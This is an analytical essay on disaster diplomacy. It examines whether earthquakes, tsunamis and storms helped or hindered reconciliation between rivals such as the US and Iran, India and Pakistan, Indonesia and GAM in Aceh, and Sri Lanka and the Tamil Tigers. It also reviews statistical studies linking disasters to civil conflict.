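Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war over their border in May 1998, and drought spread through the region while they fought. Ethiopia has no coast and relied on Eritrean ports before the war. In 2000 Eritrea offered to let relief food for Ethiopians pass through those ports, but the Ethiopian government refused and brought it in through Djibouti.

The war between Ethiopia and Eritrea ended in 2000, after an Ethiopian offensive broke through the Eritrean lines in May. The offensive is a more obvious reason for the June ceasefire than the drought, though a disaster that weakens both sides should favour peace by exhausting them. Kelman argues that both governments refused to link drought relief with peace talks because they wanted power. Kelman and Gaillard list the war among the cases in which at least one party seemed to want an excuse to avoid peace.

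The two countries signed a peace agreement that December and referred the border to a commission, which awarded the disputed town of Badme to Eritrea in 2002. Ethiopia kept the town, and the armies faced each other across the border until 2018.

### Iran and the United States

On 26 December 2003 an earthquake destroyed the Iranian city of Bam and killed as many as 30,000 people. The United States and Iran had not had diplomatic relations since the hostage crisis that began in 1979, and Bush had recently called Iran part of an "axis of evil". Even so, Iran let American relief flights land for the first time in decades, RFE/RL reported. The US government sent eight planeloads of aid and about 80 relief and medical experts, according to TerraDaily, and temporarily eased its sanctions so money and equipment could reach the city.

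Some Iranian leaders saw the American aid as more than charity. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president, said the Americans had been sending positive signals for several months (Arab News' *Tehran Sees Change in US Stance* (2004)). If he was right, relations were already improving slightly before the earthquake, and the disaster could have sped this up.

The US government then tried to go further, proposing on 30 December that Elizabeth Dole, a Republican senator and former head of the American Red Cross, bring supplies to Bam with a member of Bush's family. It would have been the first public visit by American officials since the hostage crisis. On 2 January Iran asked to hold the proposal "in abeyance", as CBS News reported in *Iran Declines Dole Quake Mission*. The State Department insisted that the visit had no political component, but anyone in Tehran would have found it hard to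 see a senator and a relative of the president as ordinary aid workers.

By then both governments were playing down the opening. Bush called the aid "the right thing to do" and repeated his demands about Iran's behaviour, RFE/RL reported. Iran's foreign minister, Kamal Kharrazi, replied that the United States would have to change its policy first (Arab News' *Iran Rebuffs US Overtures to Start Talks*). Hardliners in his government accused the Americans of using relief to meddle, according to the Sun Journal (2004). On 13 January, eighteen days after the earthquake, Kelman wrote in *Disaster Diplomacy is Dead! Long live Diplomacy!* that the episode appeared to be over, at least for now.

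Kelman and Gaillard partly blame the Dole proposal, which they treat as an example of poor political planning and media hype spoiling good intentions. The proposal may well have done harm. When another earthquake struck southern Iran in February 2005, Iran accepted help from several countries but declined American aid, a refusal Kelman and Gaillard link to memories of Bam. However, a more tactful approach would still have left the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme unresolved. Iranians elected the hardliner Mahmoud Ahmadinejad president in June 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions at the end of 2006.

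Bam itself gained less than the headlines suggested. Enia's *Between Promise and Delivery* found that much of the aid promised from around the world never arrived and that the city was still in ruins a year later.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several wars over Kashmir, including one in 1999. A military boundary called the Line of Control divides the territory between them. On 26 January 2001 an earthquake in the Indian state of Gujarat killed about 20,000 people. Pakistan sent tents and blankets, India accepted them, and Pakistan's military ruler, Pervez Musharraf, telephoned the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee.

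New peace initiatives followed, and the two leaders met at Agra in July, but the summit collapsed in acrimony. In *Will USA-Iran Disaster Diplomacy Have Longevity?*, Kelman calls the interval a "six-month honeymoon" and the earthquake a catalyst. But India had declared a ceasefire against militants in Kashmir two months before the earthquake, so a cautious opening already existed. In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and for much of 2002 the two armies stood ready for war.

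The next earthquake came when relations between India and Pakistan were better. By October 2005 a ceasefire along the Line of Control had held for almost two years, and since April a bus had carried passengers across the line. The earthquake of 8 October killed more than 70,000 people, most of them on the Pakistani side of Kashmir. Pakistan accepted Indian tents, food and medicine. It also badly needed helicopters, because landslides had blocked the mountain roads, but it would accept Indian ones only if Pakistanis flew them. India refused to send them without Indian crews.

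At the end of October the two governments agreed to open five crossing points on the Line of Control, and the first opened on 7 November. Relief goods crossed quickly, but people had to wait for both governments to approve their names. Opening the crossings was the most substantial concession in any of the early cases, because it changed arrangements on the disputed line itself. The bus service was a clear precedent, though, and officials who had spent a year negotiating it knew how to arrange a crossing.

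The peace talks ended after gunmen from Pakistan killed more than 160 people in Mumbai in November 2008. A month earlier, traders had begun using one of the crossings opened after the earthquake, and they continued until 2019. Like Cuba's food purchases, this trade continued for years after the political goodwill had gone.

### Why governments refuse an enemy's help

Aid makes the giver look generous and the receiver look needy, and enemies notice this more than friends do. LeoGrande and Jiménez write that Castro had dreaded looking like a beggar for American money since his first visit to the United States as leader, in 1959. His offer of doctors after Katrina made the Americans look like the needy ones. After Wilma, he insisted that Cuba had not asked for international aid, and he wanted to talk about regional cooperation so that the Americans would treat Cuba as an equal.

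Pride is hard to separate from objections to the terms. American offers to Cuba normally went through private groups, which let Cuban officials complain that the United States was bypassing their government. In 2008, after five storms had damaged or destroyed more than half a million homes, the Bush administration offered $5 million directly to the Cuban government without preconditions. Castro still refused, writing that Cuba could not accept a donation "from the government that blockades us". So the terms were not the main problem, at least by then. The following year, a Cuban official suggested that his government might accept hurricane aid from President Obama because the atmosphere had improved, which points to the wider relationship as the real obstacle.

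Governments also fear that cooperation will give the other side legitimacy. In 1989 American and Cuban experts discussed the safety of a nuclear plant that Cuba was building. Cuba then proposed a formal agreement, but US officials declined because they thought Castro would present it as American approval of the reactors. Iran's complaint concerned its own legitimacy. According to Radio Farda, its intelligence minister, Ali Yunessi, explained the refusal of the Dole visit by saying that the Americans had never accepted the Islamic Republic as a reality. He evidently did not want to give them a diplomatic success in Iran until they accepted it.

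Security is a more practical worry. Armed forces own many of the aircraft that are most useful in a disaster, and a foreign crew can see roads, bases and troop positions. The risk was serious in Kashmir, where the helicopters would have flown over one of the most heavily militarized areas in the world. But if Pakistan's condition and India's refusal to lend the aircraft without crews delayed rescues, both decisions also led to deaths.

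Finally, a government that asks for help admits that it cannot cope. On 1 September 2005 Bush said the United States had not asked for foreign aid after Katrina and would rise to the challenge. The State Department confirmed the same day that the country would accept offers (The Observer's *Hurricane Katrina*). A government may be able to manage alone, and outsiders often can't tell. The best clue is whether it accepts the same help from someone else, as Iran did in February 2005 and the United States did after Katrina.

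Johnson (2005) defended refusal in *Thanks, But No Thanks for Aid from Self-Serving Autocrats*, arguing that most of the 70 or more countries offering help after Katrina were sincere but that Cuba and Venezuela were not. Zunes, in *Bush Administration Refuses Cuban Offer of Medical Assistance Following Katrina*, thought the Cuban doctors could have saved hundreds of lives. Johnson was writing about motives and Zunes about the likely benefit, and a dictator who offers help for selfish reasons can still send competent doctors.

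### Why technical cooperation did not spread

Many advocates of contact with Cuba expected cooperation on small matters to lead to larger ones. The psychologist Charles Osgood had developed a version of this idea for the Cold War, in which one side makes a small concession and says it expects something in return, the other responds, and each later step is bigger. Storm forecasting should have been an ideal beginning, but Kontar and colleagues observe that American and Cuban agencies rarely went beyond it and did little together to make people less vulnerable to storms.

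LeoGrande and Jiménez argue that Osgood's method works only if both sides want to reduce tension. The United States and the Soviet Union did, because they wanted to avoid nuclear war. But the United States could tolerate a hostile Cuba without much harm to itself, and any president who changed policy toward Cuba took a political risk at home.

The hope that cooperation would lead to reconciliation also created opposition to it. People who opposed normal relations with Cuba had heard this theory too, so they fought even minor agreements as a first step towards normal relations. After the Haitian earthquake of January 2010, American relief workers quietly gave medical supplies to Cuban field hospitals, but the State Department would not admit it publicly. Officials planned a hospital that Americans would build and Cubans would staff. The plan failed when Cuba asked the United States to suspend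 a programme that encouraged Cuban doctors abroad to defect. A prominent lobbyist, Mauricio Claver-Carone, had meanwhile condemned any attempt to use the disaster as a "springboard" to better relations.

If this is typical, technical cooperation survives partly because nobody expects it to improve political relations. Forecasters who promoted their work as a path to peace might lose their permits.

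### What a few cases could not establish

Four pairs of rivals are a small sample, and two of the pairs include the United States. Cuba's many storms add less evidence than their number suggests. The embargo and Castro were there each time, so treating each refusal as a separate failure would count the same dispute several times.

Researchers chose these cases because they were interesting, which could have biased the results towards failure as well as success. An offer of aid makes the news mainly when the two governments detest each other, so the early studies also concentrated on rivals who were unlikely to reconcile under any circumstances. They paid less attention to milder quarrels, where a disaster might have been enough to bring the two sides together.

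A case outside the usual set gives some reason to suspect this. In June 1990 an earthquake killed more than 50,000 people in northern Iran. The government accepted aid from almost everyone except Israel and South Africa, and afterwards it resumed diplomatic relations with Britain, Saudi Arabia, Tunisia and Mauritania. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait that August explains these reconciliations at least as well, since it gave Iran and several of its opponents a common enemy. Still, a study of Iranian disaster diplomacy that covered only the Bam earthquake would leave out one that was followed by several reconciliations.

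The preferred explanation for the failures, that the governments did not want peace, is also hard to test. Researchers often inferred governments' motives from their actions after the disaster, then used those motives to explain the same actions. To test the explanation, they would have needed evidence from before the disaster, such as private instructions to diplomats.

Even the basic facts can be uncertain. Kelman counts Venezuela's offer after Katrina among those the United States refused, and The Observer found that American officials never confirmed accepting it, but a Venezuelan news site reported at the time that they had. With so few cases, one doubtful case changes the results noticeably. None of this early work compared these pairs with similar rivals that had no disaster, so the studies could describe how offers failed but could not measure how often a disaster improves relations.

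## Aceh and Sri Lanka after the 2004 tsunami

The conflicts in Aceh and Sri Lanka were civil wars, so they provide only indirect evidence about rival states. Hostile states can exchange aid without disputing each other's right to exist, but a government that lets rebels distribute relief on its territory comes close to treating them as another government. Civil wars are usually fought over whether the rebels should govern.

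Researchers find it useful to compare Aceh and Sri Lanka because the same tsunami hit both during long separatist conflicts. On 26 December 2004, an earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean. It killed an estimated 130,000 to 170,000 people in the Indonesian province of Aceh and more than 30,000 in Sri Lanka. Less than eight months later, the Indonesian government signed a settlement with the rebel Free Aceh Movement (GAM). In Sri Lanka, the government and the Tamil Tigers were heading back to full war by the middle of 2006. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the tsunami killed four or five times as many people in Aceh and a much larger share of the population.

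### Aceh's failed agreements

Aceh lies at the northern tip of Sumatra. Hasan di Tiro founded GAM in December 1976 and declared the province independent, when most of the revenue from its growing gas industry was going to Jakarta. He soon fled abroad and led the movement from Stockholm. The army's campaign against GAM in the 1990s killed at least a thousand people and turned many other Acehnese against Indonesia.

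*Reconfiguring politics* (Aguswandi and Large, 2008) collects accounts of the peace process from the mediator and from negotiators on both sides. Two earlier agreements had failed. A new Swiss organisation, the Henry Dunant Centre, arranged the first, the "humanitarian pause" of May 2000, so that aid could reach civilians. GAM used the pause to recruit and to collect what it called taxes, while the army sent reinforcements. The pause collapsed in 2001. Later that year the government offered Aceh "special autonomy" and most of its gas revenue, but GAM refused.

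The second agreement, of December 2002, called for a ceasefire, after which GAM would put its weapons into storage and the army would move to defensive positions. The Acehnese would discuss their political future only after these steps. Violence dropped sharply for a few weeks. But the government regarded autonomy as its final offer, while GAM saw it as a starting point for independence. A joint committee investigated violations but could not make either side accept its findings, and mobs backed by the security forces attacked its offices. On 19 May 2003 President Megawati Sukarnoputri imposed martial law.

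The army sent about 35,000 troops and closed the province to nearly all outsiders. By mid-2004 it claimed to have killed almost 2,000 rebels and arrested 2,100 more, though nobody could verify this. According to International Crisis Group's *Aceh* (2005), the offensive disrupted GAM's supply lines and drove its fighters out of the towns, and its field commanders became interested in a way out of the war. The war was also expensive for the government. Megawati's successor later put the cost at $130 million a year.

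### Who was talking before the tsunami

In September 2004 Indonesians elected a retired general, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, as president. As Megawati's security minister, he had helped persuade her to accept the 2002 agreement. His vice-president, Jusuf Kalla, was a businessman who had mediated conflicts elsewhere in Indonesia.

Kalla had been looking for a deal in Aceh since before the election. In early 2004 he sent his deputy to Finland to see Juha Christensen, a businessman who knew GAM's exiled leaders. Through Christensen, the Indonesians reached Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland.

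One of Kalla's two channels to GAM bypassed the exiles. On 31 October 2004 his envoys signed nine points of agreement in Kuala Lumpur with two minor GAM members, who claimed to act for the movement's top field commander, Muzakkir Manaf. Under the deal, the government would give land to the fighters, about $6 million to people Muzakkir recommended, two Boeing 737s to the province and free electricity to its mosques. GAM would hand over 900 weapons. Nobody had consulted the exiles, and they rejected the deal when it leaked. The channel had failed by 4 December, three weeks before the tsunami, when GAM issued a circular in di Tiro's name warning commanders not to let the government fool them.

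The other channel was more promising. Kelman and Gaillard's Humanitarian Practice Network article dates the start of secret peace talks to 24 December, two days before the tsunami. Ahtisaari, the mediator, recalled only that Christensen visited him a few days before Christmas and told him both parties would come to Helsinki if he agreed to mediate. *Armed Separatism and the 2004 Tsunami in Aceh* (Waizenegger 2007), which draws on 61 interviews, dates the invitation to four days before the tsunami. Ahtisaari did not meet GAM's leaders until early January, and the two sides first sat down together on 27 January. Before the tsunami, the two sides therefore had a likely mediator and a promise to attend, but negotiations had not begun.

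It is hard to say how firm the promise was. Kalla said he had real success only after the tsunami, when European ambassadors helped him arrange a meeting. The month before the disaster, he had said the government did not want third parties in the peace process. The International Crisis Group reported that Yudhoyono's decision to send a team to Helsinki surprised everyone, apparently including GAM.

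However, outsiders knew very little about these contacts. On 7 January, International Crisis Group's *After the Wave* (2005) said new peace talks were unlikely any time soon. Indonesia's foreign minister announced them twelve days later. If specialists on the war could miss the preparations, their surprise is weak evidence that the tsunami caused the talks.

### From the tsunami to the Helsinki Memorandum

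GAM declared a ceasefire within days of the tsunami. Yudhoyono urged the rebels to come out and join the rest of the country, but the army kept fighting. In January its chief of staff announced that soldiers had killed 208 rebels in the three weeks after the disaster. Enia's *Peace in its Wake?* compares this with an earlier rate of about 115 a month. GAM replied that most of the dead were unarmed civilians, but on either account, compassion for the tsunami's victims had not stopped the war.

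The first round of talks went badly. GAM's negotiators, Nur Djuli and Nurdin Abdul Rahman, recalled that Ahtisaari told them not to waste his time with independence or a referendum. They replied that they could pack their bags. He apologised the next day for being blunt. GAM proposed a fifteen-year ceasefire followed by a referendum, but the government rejected this because it expected GAM to use the time to regroup.

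In February GAM gave up its demand for independence. On the first evening of the second round of talks, its negotiators contacted the commanders in Aceh, waited about six hours for their answer, and then proposed "self-government" within Indonesia. The two negotiators admitted that this was in many ways another word for autonomy, but Acehnese people associated "autonomy" with murder and torture by soldiers who went unpunished.

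Ahtisaari also abandoned the sequence of 2002, which had left the hardest question until last. Under his rule, nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, so either side could explore a concession without being bound by it. In May he travelled to Jakarta and urged the government to withdraw troops involved in atrocities. Local political parties remained in dispute until the last day, when the government finally agreed to allow them. The two sides signed a Memorandum of Understanding in Helsinki on 15 August 2005. Its main terms were:

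- Aceh would remain part of Indonesia but run its own affairs, except in foreign policy, defence, national security, monetary and fiscal matters, justice and freedom of religion.
- The province would keep 70% of the revenue from its oil, gas and other natural resources.
- Acehnese people could form local political parties, which Indonesia had long prohibited.
- GAM would disband its 3,000 fighters and hand over 840 weapons by the end of the year, while the government withdrew the soldiers and police it had sent from outside the province.
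- The government would pardon GAM's members and free its prisoners within fifteen days, and later set up a human rights court and a truth commission.
- Monitors from the European Union and south-east Asian countries would oversee all this, and the head of their mission could settle disputes with binding rulings.

The tsunami influenced the text of the peace agreement in at least two places. The parties declared that only peace would allow Aceh to rebuild, and the government gave GAM representatives a role in the reconstruction agency.

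The monitoring mission was a large concession by Jakarta. East Timor had voted to leave Indonesia in a UN-supervised referendum in 1999, and many officials believed foreigners wanted to break up the rest of the country. The German research institute SWP noted that even as the negotiations ended, it was unclear whether the government would accept international observers. An East-West Center study listed stronger monitoring among the features that distinguished the Memorandum from earlier accords.

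### Sri Lanka's aid agreement and the return to war

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam had fought since the early 1980s for a separate Tamil state in the north and east of Sri Lanka. By 2004 the war had killed about 65,000 people. Norway brokered a ceasefire in 2002, but peace talks stopped the following year and tension was rising before the tsunami. Unlike GAM, the Tigers governed a large area, where they collected taxes and ran their own police and courts.

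According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Tsunami's Wake, Peace Takes Hold in Aceh*, Sri Lankans on both sides sheltered and fed survivors from the other in the first days after the tsunami. Their leaders soon argued about aid. The Tigers accused the government of keeping it from Tamil areas, and the government accused the Tigers of mismanaging what they received. President Chandrika Kumaratunga invited the Tigers to join a national task force, but their political chief dismissed the invitation as a propaganda trick.

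The Tigers wanted foreign donors to send aid directly to the areas they held. Kumaratunga's government could hardly agree, because direct delivery would have implied that the Tigers, whom the United States and Britain considered terrorists, were a legitimate authority. The government even stopped the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, from visiting the north-east.

After six months, at the end of June 2005, the two sides compromised on the Post-Tsunami Operational Management Structure, usually called P-TOMS. Committees of Tigers, officials and Muslims would recommend and monitor projects in the damaged areas, giving the Tigers a greater role in distributing more than $3 billion in aid. The tsunami had directly prompted this new agreement, which was the closest Sri Lanka came to successful disaster diplomacy.

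The agreement lasted only weeks. A Sinhalese nationalist party left the governing coalition in protest and petitioned the Supreme Court, which suspended it in July. The government made little effort to revive it.

In August 2005 an assassin shot dead the foreign minister, Lakshman Kadirgamar, a Tamil who had persuaded other countries to outlaw the Tigers. The government blamed the Tigers, who denied it. Norwegian officials counted 190 killings between February and October that year, compared with 60 in all of 2004.

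In November 2005 Mahinda Rajapaksa won the presidential election and took a much harder line on Tamil autonomy. The Tigers had organised a boycott among Tamil voters, which probably helped him because Tamils were more likely to support his opponent, Ranil Wickremesinghe, who had signed the 2002 ceasefire as prime minister. Full-scale war resumed in 2006. The army defeated the Tigers in May 2009 and killed their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran. Thousands of civilians died in the last months of the war.

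Kelman and Gaillard conclude that the war resumed regardless of the tsunami. They are right that the ceasefire was already failing and that killings by either side can be explained without a natural disaster. But the dispute over aid split Kumaratunga's coalition five months before the election and gave both the Tigers and the Sinhalese nationalists a new grievance. The tsunami most likely made an existing trend somewhat worse.

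### Why one war ended and the other did not

The simplest explanation is that talks in Aceh began before the tsunami. *Wave of peace?* (Gaillard, Clavé and Kelman, 2008) makes this case and treats the tsunami as a catalyst. But earlier talks alone do not explain why Sri Lanka fared differently, since it already had a stronger basis for peace than Aceh: a signed ceasefire, foreign monitors and a record of formal negotiations. Contacts in Aceh were resuming in late 2004, however, while those in Sri Lanka had been stalled for more than a year. Similarly, Greek-Turkish contacts were improving before the 1999 earthquakes but not before the 2020 earthquake.

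Jason Enia attributes the different outcomes to bargaining strength. A separatist movement claims that it can govern, and a disaster gives it a chance to prove this by burying the dead, sheltering survivors and distributing food. GAM's fighters came down from the hills and tried to do these things, but the army controlled the aid and accused them of attacking convoys. Enia argues that this made GAM look weak and led it to lower its demands. The Tigers ran a fairly effective relief operation that the government could not stop, which in his view made them look strong and led them to raise their demands.

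Enia identifies a real difference between the two groups, but the tsunami did not create it. The offensive that began in 2003 had already weakened GAM, and the Tigers already had their police and courts. Waizenegger reaches the opposite conclusion about Aceh, arguing that the tsunami strengthened GAM politically, because foreign governments were now watching, and reduced the army's influence. The Memorandum partly supports both views. GAM dropped independence, as Enia would expect, but it also obtained foreign monitors and local parties, which a movement with no bargaining power would have struggled to get.

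The timing in Sri Lanka is also a problem for Enia's hypothesis, because the Tigers hardened their position after a nationalist party and a court had stopped the aid agreement. Enia warns that two cases cannot test his hypothesis.

*Peace in the Wake of Disaster?* (Le Billon and Waizenegger, 2007) emphasises who controlled the territory and how much access outsiders gained. The army in Aceh soon regained control of the devastated coast, but it could no longer keep outsiders out of the province. Within about ten days, 300 to 500 journalists were there. During 2005, 124 international charities and 430 Indonesian ones worked in the province, along with dozens of UN and government agencies. Their presence made it harder for either side to fight openly or abuse civilians. It also gave foreign governments a reason to press for peace, since their staff and money were at risk.

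This explanation fits the contrast well. Sri Lanka already had foreign monitors and mediators, so the arrival of aid workers changed less there. The Tigers also held territory, so aid could not reach the people in it without some decision about the Tigers' authority. International Crisis Group wrongly predicted that there would be no early talks in Aceh, but in the same article it expected the relief effort to keep the province open and create pressure to end the state of emergency.

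Kyle Beardsley and Brian McQuinn, in *Rebel Groups as Predatory Organizations* (2009), look instead at how each rebel group got its resources. A group that lives off the local population suffers when that population does, and loses support if it obstructs relief. A group with money from abroad depends less on local people's welfare and support. GAM's local commanders taxed the people around them, and many of its fighters lost relatives in the tsunami. The Tigers received donations from Tamils overseas. But they also taxed people at home, and some of GAM's men had a profitable arrangement with palm-oil dealers, so the two groups differed only in degree.

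All these explanations focus more on the rebels than on the governments, but the two governments also differed greatly. Yudhoyono had just won Indonesia's first direct presidential election and had influence in the army. Kalla kept the terms of the talks from parliament until after the signing. When members demanded to know what he was discussing, he told them they didn't need to, and he later said they would have opposed him. Kumaratunga led a fragile coalition and had to defend a much smaller agreement in public. Indonesia's parliament might well have blocked the Memorandum if it had seen a draft, just as Sri Lankan politicians blocked P-TOMS.

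The explanations are compatible, and two wars are too few to separate their effects. Aceh's rebels were weaker and depended more on local people, and they faced a stronger government. The province had also just been opened, and talks were about to begin. In Sri Lanka, nearly all of these conditions were reversed.

### What the former fighters say

Many who fought in Aceh give the tsunami more credit for the peace than researchers do. Irwandi Yusuf, a GAM intelligence officer, was in prison in Banda Aceh when the wave broke down the walls. He climbed to the roof, escaped and eventually joined GAM's team in Finland. "The tsunami changed our minds," he told the Los Angeles Times in October 2005. He said his movement wanted to concentrate on rebuilding because so many people were suffering.

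Another fighter, Samsul Fuadi, lost his parents and his sister but kept fighting. Two weeks after the tsunami he took part in a battle that killed seven people, six of them civilians searching the rubble for things to salvage. He said this made him think about the innocent people who had died because of his struggle. His story suggests that grief can change a fighter's mind, though not immediately.

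Fighters can report their own feelings better than anyone else, but they also had a reason to emphasise the tsunami. It let them say they had given up independence out of compassion and not because the army had beaten them. In 2008 Irwandi insisted that GAM had been regaining strength and had not lost the war. Other evidence contradicts him. Weapons were so scarce that fighters shared guns, and the offensive that began in 2003 had seriously disrupted GAM's supply lines. By 2008 Irwandi also gave a more careful account of the tsunami, saying that the peace process had begun before it and that the disaster hastened its conclusion.

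Negotiators tended to say that the tsunami had pushed the other side to negotiate. Djuli and Nurdin, who negotiated for GAM, thought it gave foreign governments strong reasons to bring Jakarta to the table. Hamid Awaluddin, who led the government's team, described how Kalla summoned seven ambassadors and asked their governments to press GAM's leaders in Sweden. Kalla told the ambassadors that their aid workers could not build roads if they risked being kidnapped. Both accounts may be true, and in both, foreign pressure mattered at least as much as sympathy.

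The evidence that the disaster exhausted the two sides is weaker. The tsunami left almost 2,700 soldiers and police dead or missing, but the government could replace them. GAM lost about 70 fighters in the field and another 100 members in flooded prisons, a small number compared with its losses over the previous two years. If exhaustion made the conflict ripe for settlement, it came from the war rather than the tsunami.

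Waizenegger judges that peace would have been "highly unlikely" without the tsunami, although it did not trigger the efforts to make peace. Climate Diplomacy's *The Indian Ocean Tsunami of 2004 in Aceh, Indonesia* wrongly lists him among those who see no significant effect. His view is plausible but probably a little too strong. Before the tsunami, the two sides had apparently agreed to meet, and GAM's losses would have pushed it towards concessions anyway. The tsunami contributed most clearly to foreign involvement. The Indonesian government had recently opposed any third party in the process, but after the tsunami it accepted a foreign mission with the power to overrule it. The lack of such a mission had helped to wreck the 2002 agreement.

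### How the settlement has held

GAM handed in its weapons on schedule, and the extra troops withdrew by the end of 2005. In December 2006 the Acehnese elected Irwandi governor, with 38% of the vote. The monitors left the same month. Aspinall (2006) wrote in *Aceh* that the remarkably low level of violence had made the province a possible model for resolving conflicts elsewhere.

The Indonesian parliament did not honour all of the terms. The 2006 law that put the Memorandum into effect dropped the provision for civil courts in Aceh to try soldiers and the requirement that Aceh's leaders consent to national measures affecting the province. It also reduced Aceh's share of resource revenue, to 60% according to Kelman and Gaillard, though Waizenegger reports a much deeper cut. Irwandi complained in 2008 that the government had issued only one of the six or seven regulations needed to carry out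 the law, and he thought the monitors had left too soon.

Some former fighters turned to extortion, and old hostilities occasionally led to killings. In April 2008, after a dispute with former pro-government militiamen over a bus station, a mob attacked an office of GAM's veterans in central Aceh and murdered six people. It was the worst violence since the peace agreement was signed, but the war did not restart.

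GAM had not returned to war by August 2025, the twentieth anniversary of the Memorandum. Its veterans had formed a party and won provincial elections, and Muzakkir Manaf, the commander whom Kalla's envoys had courted in 2004, had become governor that February. But Aceh still had no human rights court, and Jakarta still refused to recognise the provincial flag because it was GAM's old one.

In late November 2025 a cyclone caused floods and landslides that killed more than a thousand people across northern and western Sumatra, hundreds of them in Aceh. President Prabowo Subianto's government declined to declare a national disaster and said Indonesia could manage without foreign help. Villagers in Aceh put up white flags to show that they needed that help. On 25 December, the day before the tsunami's anniversary, soldiers near the city of Lhokseumawe broke up a convoy of demonstrators, some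 of whom carried GAM's flag. The anger echoed the old complaint that Jakarta neglected the province, but the demonstrators' main demand was that the government declare a national disaster and send more help.

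## Statistical studies of disasters and civil wars since 2007

Researchers had half a dozen explanations for why the two wars in places hit by the tsunami ended differently. To choose among these explanations, they needed to study many more wars, including some without a disaster. They used data on most of the world's countries over several decades to compare years with and without a disaster, controlling for poverty, population and type of government.

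Few researchers had studied disasters and civil wars statistically before 2007. Philip Nel and Marjolein Righarts, political scientists in New Zealand, complained that hardly anyone had studied the subject systematically, according to the blog New Security Beat. Case studies have remained more common. Of the 60 articles from 2007 to 2019 in the Global Challenges Foundation review, 45 dealt with particular countries, mostly in Asia.

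Researchers can use large samples to study three separate questions: whether disasters start civil wars, whether they change the intensity of wars already under way, and whether they bring the two sides to talks. Disasters could cause both more new wars and more ceasefires. A flood in a country at peace may give ruined farmers a reason to join a rebellion, while a flood during a war may wash away the rebels' food.

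### Do disasters start civil wars?

The main studies of whether disasters make civil conflict more likely reached three different answers. Brancati (2007) found that earthquakes make conflict within states more likely, and Nel and Righarts (2008) found the same for natural disasters in general. Omelicheva (2011) found little effect. Slettebak (2012) found that countries hit by climate-related disasters have a lower risk of civil war.

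| Study | Countries and years | Disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Brancati | 185 countries, 1975–2002 | Earthquakes |
| Nel and Righarts | 187 political units, 1950–2000 | All kinds, including epidemics |
| Omelicheva | Worldwide, 1955–2008 | Ten kinds, separately and together |
| Slettebak | Worldwide, since 1950 | Climate-related, such as storms, floods and droughts |

Brancati treated earthquakes as a natural experiment, since no government controls where they strike. She argued that they cause conflict by creating shortages that people fight over. The effect was larger for stronger earthquakes and for those that struck densely populated areas of poorer countries. This supports her explanation, because a country that was violent for unrelated reasons should be about as violent after a weak earthquake as after a strong one. But she measured the incidence of conflict, which counts continuing wars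 as well as new ones.

Nel and Righarts estimated that a country with one natural disaster was 30% more likely to have violent civil conflict than a country with none. The figure was 50% for sudden disasters and about 18% for slower ones, according to Disaster Prevention and Management's *Disasters may lead to civil war* (2009). These are relative increases in a small risk. If a country had a 2% chance of a new conflict in a given year, a 30% increase would raise it to 2.6%. The risk was concentrated in low- and middle-income countries with marked inequality, slow growth and a political system between democracy and autocracy.

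Omelicheva tested whether disasters add anything to what those political conditions already predict. She began with a model from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded panel of American academics. The model predicts instability from only four factors: the type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. It classifies about 80% of cases correctly. "Instability" here includes genocides and violent or sudden changes of regime as well as civil wars.

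Her method came from epidemiology, where researchers use it to study rare diseases. She matched each country that became unstable with randomly chosen stable countries from the same region and compared their conditions two years before the instability began. Azerbaijan, for example, had an abrupt change of regime in 1993, so she compared its conditions in 1991 with those of three European countries that stayed stable until 1997. She repeated the analysis twice with new random sets of stable countries.

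In one of the three sets, each additional disaster raised the odds of instability by 31%, and an earthquake more than doubled them. Neither result appeared in the other two sets. Disasters that killed at least 1,000 people had no significant effect in any of them. Political conditions consistently mattered far more. The odds of instability were around 50 times higher in partial democracies split by factions than in full autocracies. Omelicheva concluded that a disaster can set off a crisis only in a state that is already prone to one.

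Slettebak added disasters to an established model of civil war and found that this improved its predictions. Disasters were associated with a lower risk of civil war, though most people had expected a higher one. He worried that blaming wars on the climate would draw attention away from poverty and bad government.

### Why the answers differ

Brancati studied earthquakes and Slettebak mostly studied weather disasters, which may partly explain why their results differ. It can't be the whole explanation, because Nel and Righarts found that sudden climate-related disasters were among those that most raised the risk of conflict.

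The choice of control variables probably matters more. Bad government can lead to both deadly disasters and civil wars, so a model that measures the quality of government poorly will overstate the effect of disasters. This would explain why the effect shrank once Omelicheva controlled for regime type.

Better controls can remove a false link, but they wouldn't by themselves explain the lower risk that Slettebak found. One possible reason is solidarity, since some researchers have found that people trust their neighbours more after a disaster. Another is repression, which may well prevent a rebellion without reconciling the two sides. The Global Challenges Foundation review cites large-sample studies in which governments became more repressive after disasters. After the 1992 Cairo earthquake, Islamic groups delivered aid faster than the state did, and the government froze their funds and arrested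 people.

How researchers measure disasters is another difficulty. Like many others, Omelicheva used EM-DAT, a database that includes an event if it killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or an appeal for foreign help. A storm that would do little harm in a rich country can meet these criteria in a poor one. In *When conflict becomes calamity*, Hänze (2025) showed that fighting also made storms deadlier in the Philippines. He collected the deaths by province from every major tropical storm between 2009 and 2019. After he allowed for wind, rain and the number of people exposed, provinces that had seen unusually heavy fighting before a storm lost more people than provinces with little or none.

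Typhoon Haiyan in 2013 shows how this can happen. War between the government and communist rebels had driven many people into illegal settlements around the city of Tacloban. They were reluctant to leave before the storm because they suspected the government wanted to evict them. Only 3,105 of the city's roughly 220,000 inhabitants evacuated early, and more than 2,200 people died there. A count of deadly disasters therefore partly reflects the effects of war. Brancati avoids much of this problem by using magnitude, which is a reason to take her result seriously.

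A later study, *Multi-method evidence for when and how climate-related disasters contribute to armed conflict*, found that disasters raised the risk of conflict mainly in countries with large populations, low human development and ethnic groups shut out of power. In such countries, almost a third of the conflicts that began between 1980 and 2016 did so within seven days of a disaster. Some of these were surely coincidences, because a large country with ten recorded disasters a year could spend up to 70 days, nearly a fifth of the year, within a week of one.

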